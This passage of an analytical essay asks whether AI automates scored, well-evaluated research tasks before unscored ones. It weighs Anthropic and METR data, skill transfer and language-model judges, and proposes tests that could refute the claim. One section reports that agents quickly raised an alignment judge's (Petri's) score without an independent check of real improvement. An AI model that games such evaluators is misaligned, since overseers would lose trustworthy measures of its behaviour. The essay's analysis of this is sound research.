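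The best model's proposal won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The test also favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20 percent of the time.

These results, also self-reported, fit the claim that judgement lags behind well-scored engineering. They don't show that judgement is improving more slowly, because a 13-point gain in choosing the next step and a rise from 3x to 52x in code speedup can't be compared on a common scale.

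### Other explanations for the pattern

Automation is also easier to notice where scores exist. Wei supports his rule by observing that AI has solved most benchmarks. But he also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, so they provide little evidence about how AI has done on other tasks. Researchers have practical reasons to keep using them. Tam and colleagues chose two for their study of research agents because every attempt gets a score, which let them follow progress throughout a run.

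Suppose AI has automated 20 of 50 scored tasks and 20 of 50 unscored ones. If people notice every success on the scored tasks but only one in five on the unscored ones, they will count 20 successes against 4. Scored tasks will seem five times as likely to be automated, although the rates are the same. The studies by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues are valuable because people examined the unscored work too.

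Tasks with good evaluators may also have more published research for a model to learn from. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents working on sycophancy achieved 29.4 percent of the possible improvement when they began with a literature review and 20.7 percent without one. Preventing the agents from seeing one another's results lowered the figure from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each setting had only one run, but the literature review seems to have mattered at least as much as sharing results. Most of the agents' ideas were also close to existing work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research.

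Task length could also matter. Chen and colleagues' agents ran half-hour experiments, while the open research questions required days of connected work. Agents have more chances to make mistakes on longer tasks, whether or not those tasks have a score.

Demand may influence both evaluators and automation. A company that spends heavily on training models has good reason to write a reliable speed test for its training code and to have AI improve that code. The test helps the AI, but the company does both because it wants faster training. An evaluator for a task that nobody needs might not lead to automation.

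### Carrying skill over to unscored tasks

The order of automation could depend much less on evaluators if models become good at unscored research by practising on scored tasks. Srikanth and colleagues found that skill can carry over between subjects. Their system improved a research agent on machine learning, programming contests and the design of other agents. The improved agent was also better at speeding progress on a physics-based weather forecasting model, which none of those tasks involved. But the forecasts were also scored, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to unscored work.

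Anthropic's own usage data are more direct evidence. The company reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The problems in these sessions had no clear specification, and even the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of problems may have changed over that period.

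Open-ended problems can also have solutions that are easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, but confirming the fix only required checking whether the jobs still crashed. Success on such problems is weaker evidence that AI will soon be good at choosing research questions, because there is no comparable check for those choices.

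Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to prepare agents for research that people can't judge reliably, one of which is to train them on tasks that are easier to check. But researchers can't directly measure whether this training worked, because the tasks they care about have no reliable check.

Language-model judges could supply some of the missing scores, and METR identifies their quality as an important uncertainty. In Wang's experiments with small models, no judge clearly improved the answers. When Chen and colleagues used a judge to reject ideas that weren't novel enough, the winning methods' novelty scores rose by more than 20 points on both faults tested, but in Petri the new method did much better on one fault and worse on the other.

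Another of their experiments looks more promising. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and used Petri's scores as feedback. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Petri both guided the search and measured its result, so the experiment shows that agents can raise a judge's score quickly. Measuring how much the model's behaviour improved would require an independent test.

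### What would refute the claim

Wei's claim is hard to refute as he states it. He limits his prediction to solvable tasks, so if AI fails at a task with a good evaluator, a supporter can say that the task may have no solution. And if AI succeeds at a task with no programmed check, a supporter can say that a language-model judge or the user's reaction was the evaluator. A fair test would require choosing the tasks and rating their evaluators before anyone knows the results.

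Researchers could then pair tasks that are similar in length, commercial value and amount of published work but differ in evaluator quality. Experts would judge the work on both tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI did it, and the researchers would record on which task AI matched people first. If evaluator quality made no difference, the task with the better evaluator would come first in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time, so that result would be good evidence for the claim. If it came first in only about half of the pairs, evaluator quality would be a poor guide to what AI will automate next.

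An experiment could also test whether good evaluators cause research to be automated sooner. Researchers would write good evaluators for a random half of a set of unscored tasks, then give AI agents the same budget for every task. If experts rated the agents' work equally highly on both halves, the main reason to expect research with good evaluators to be automated first would no longer hold.
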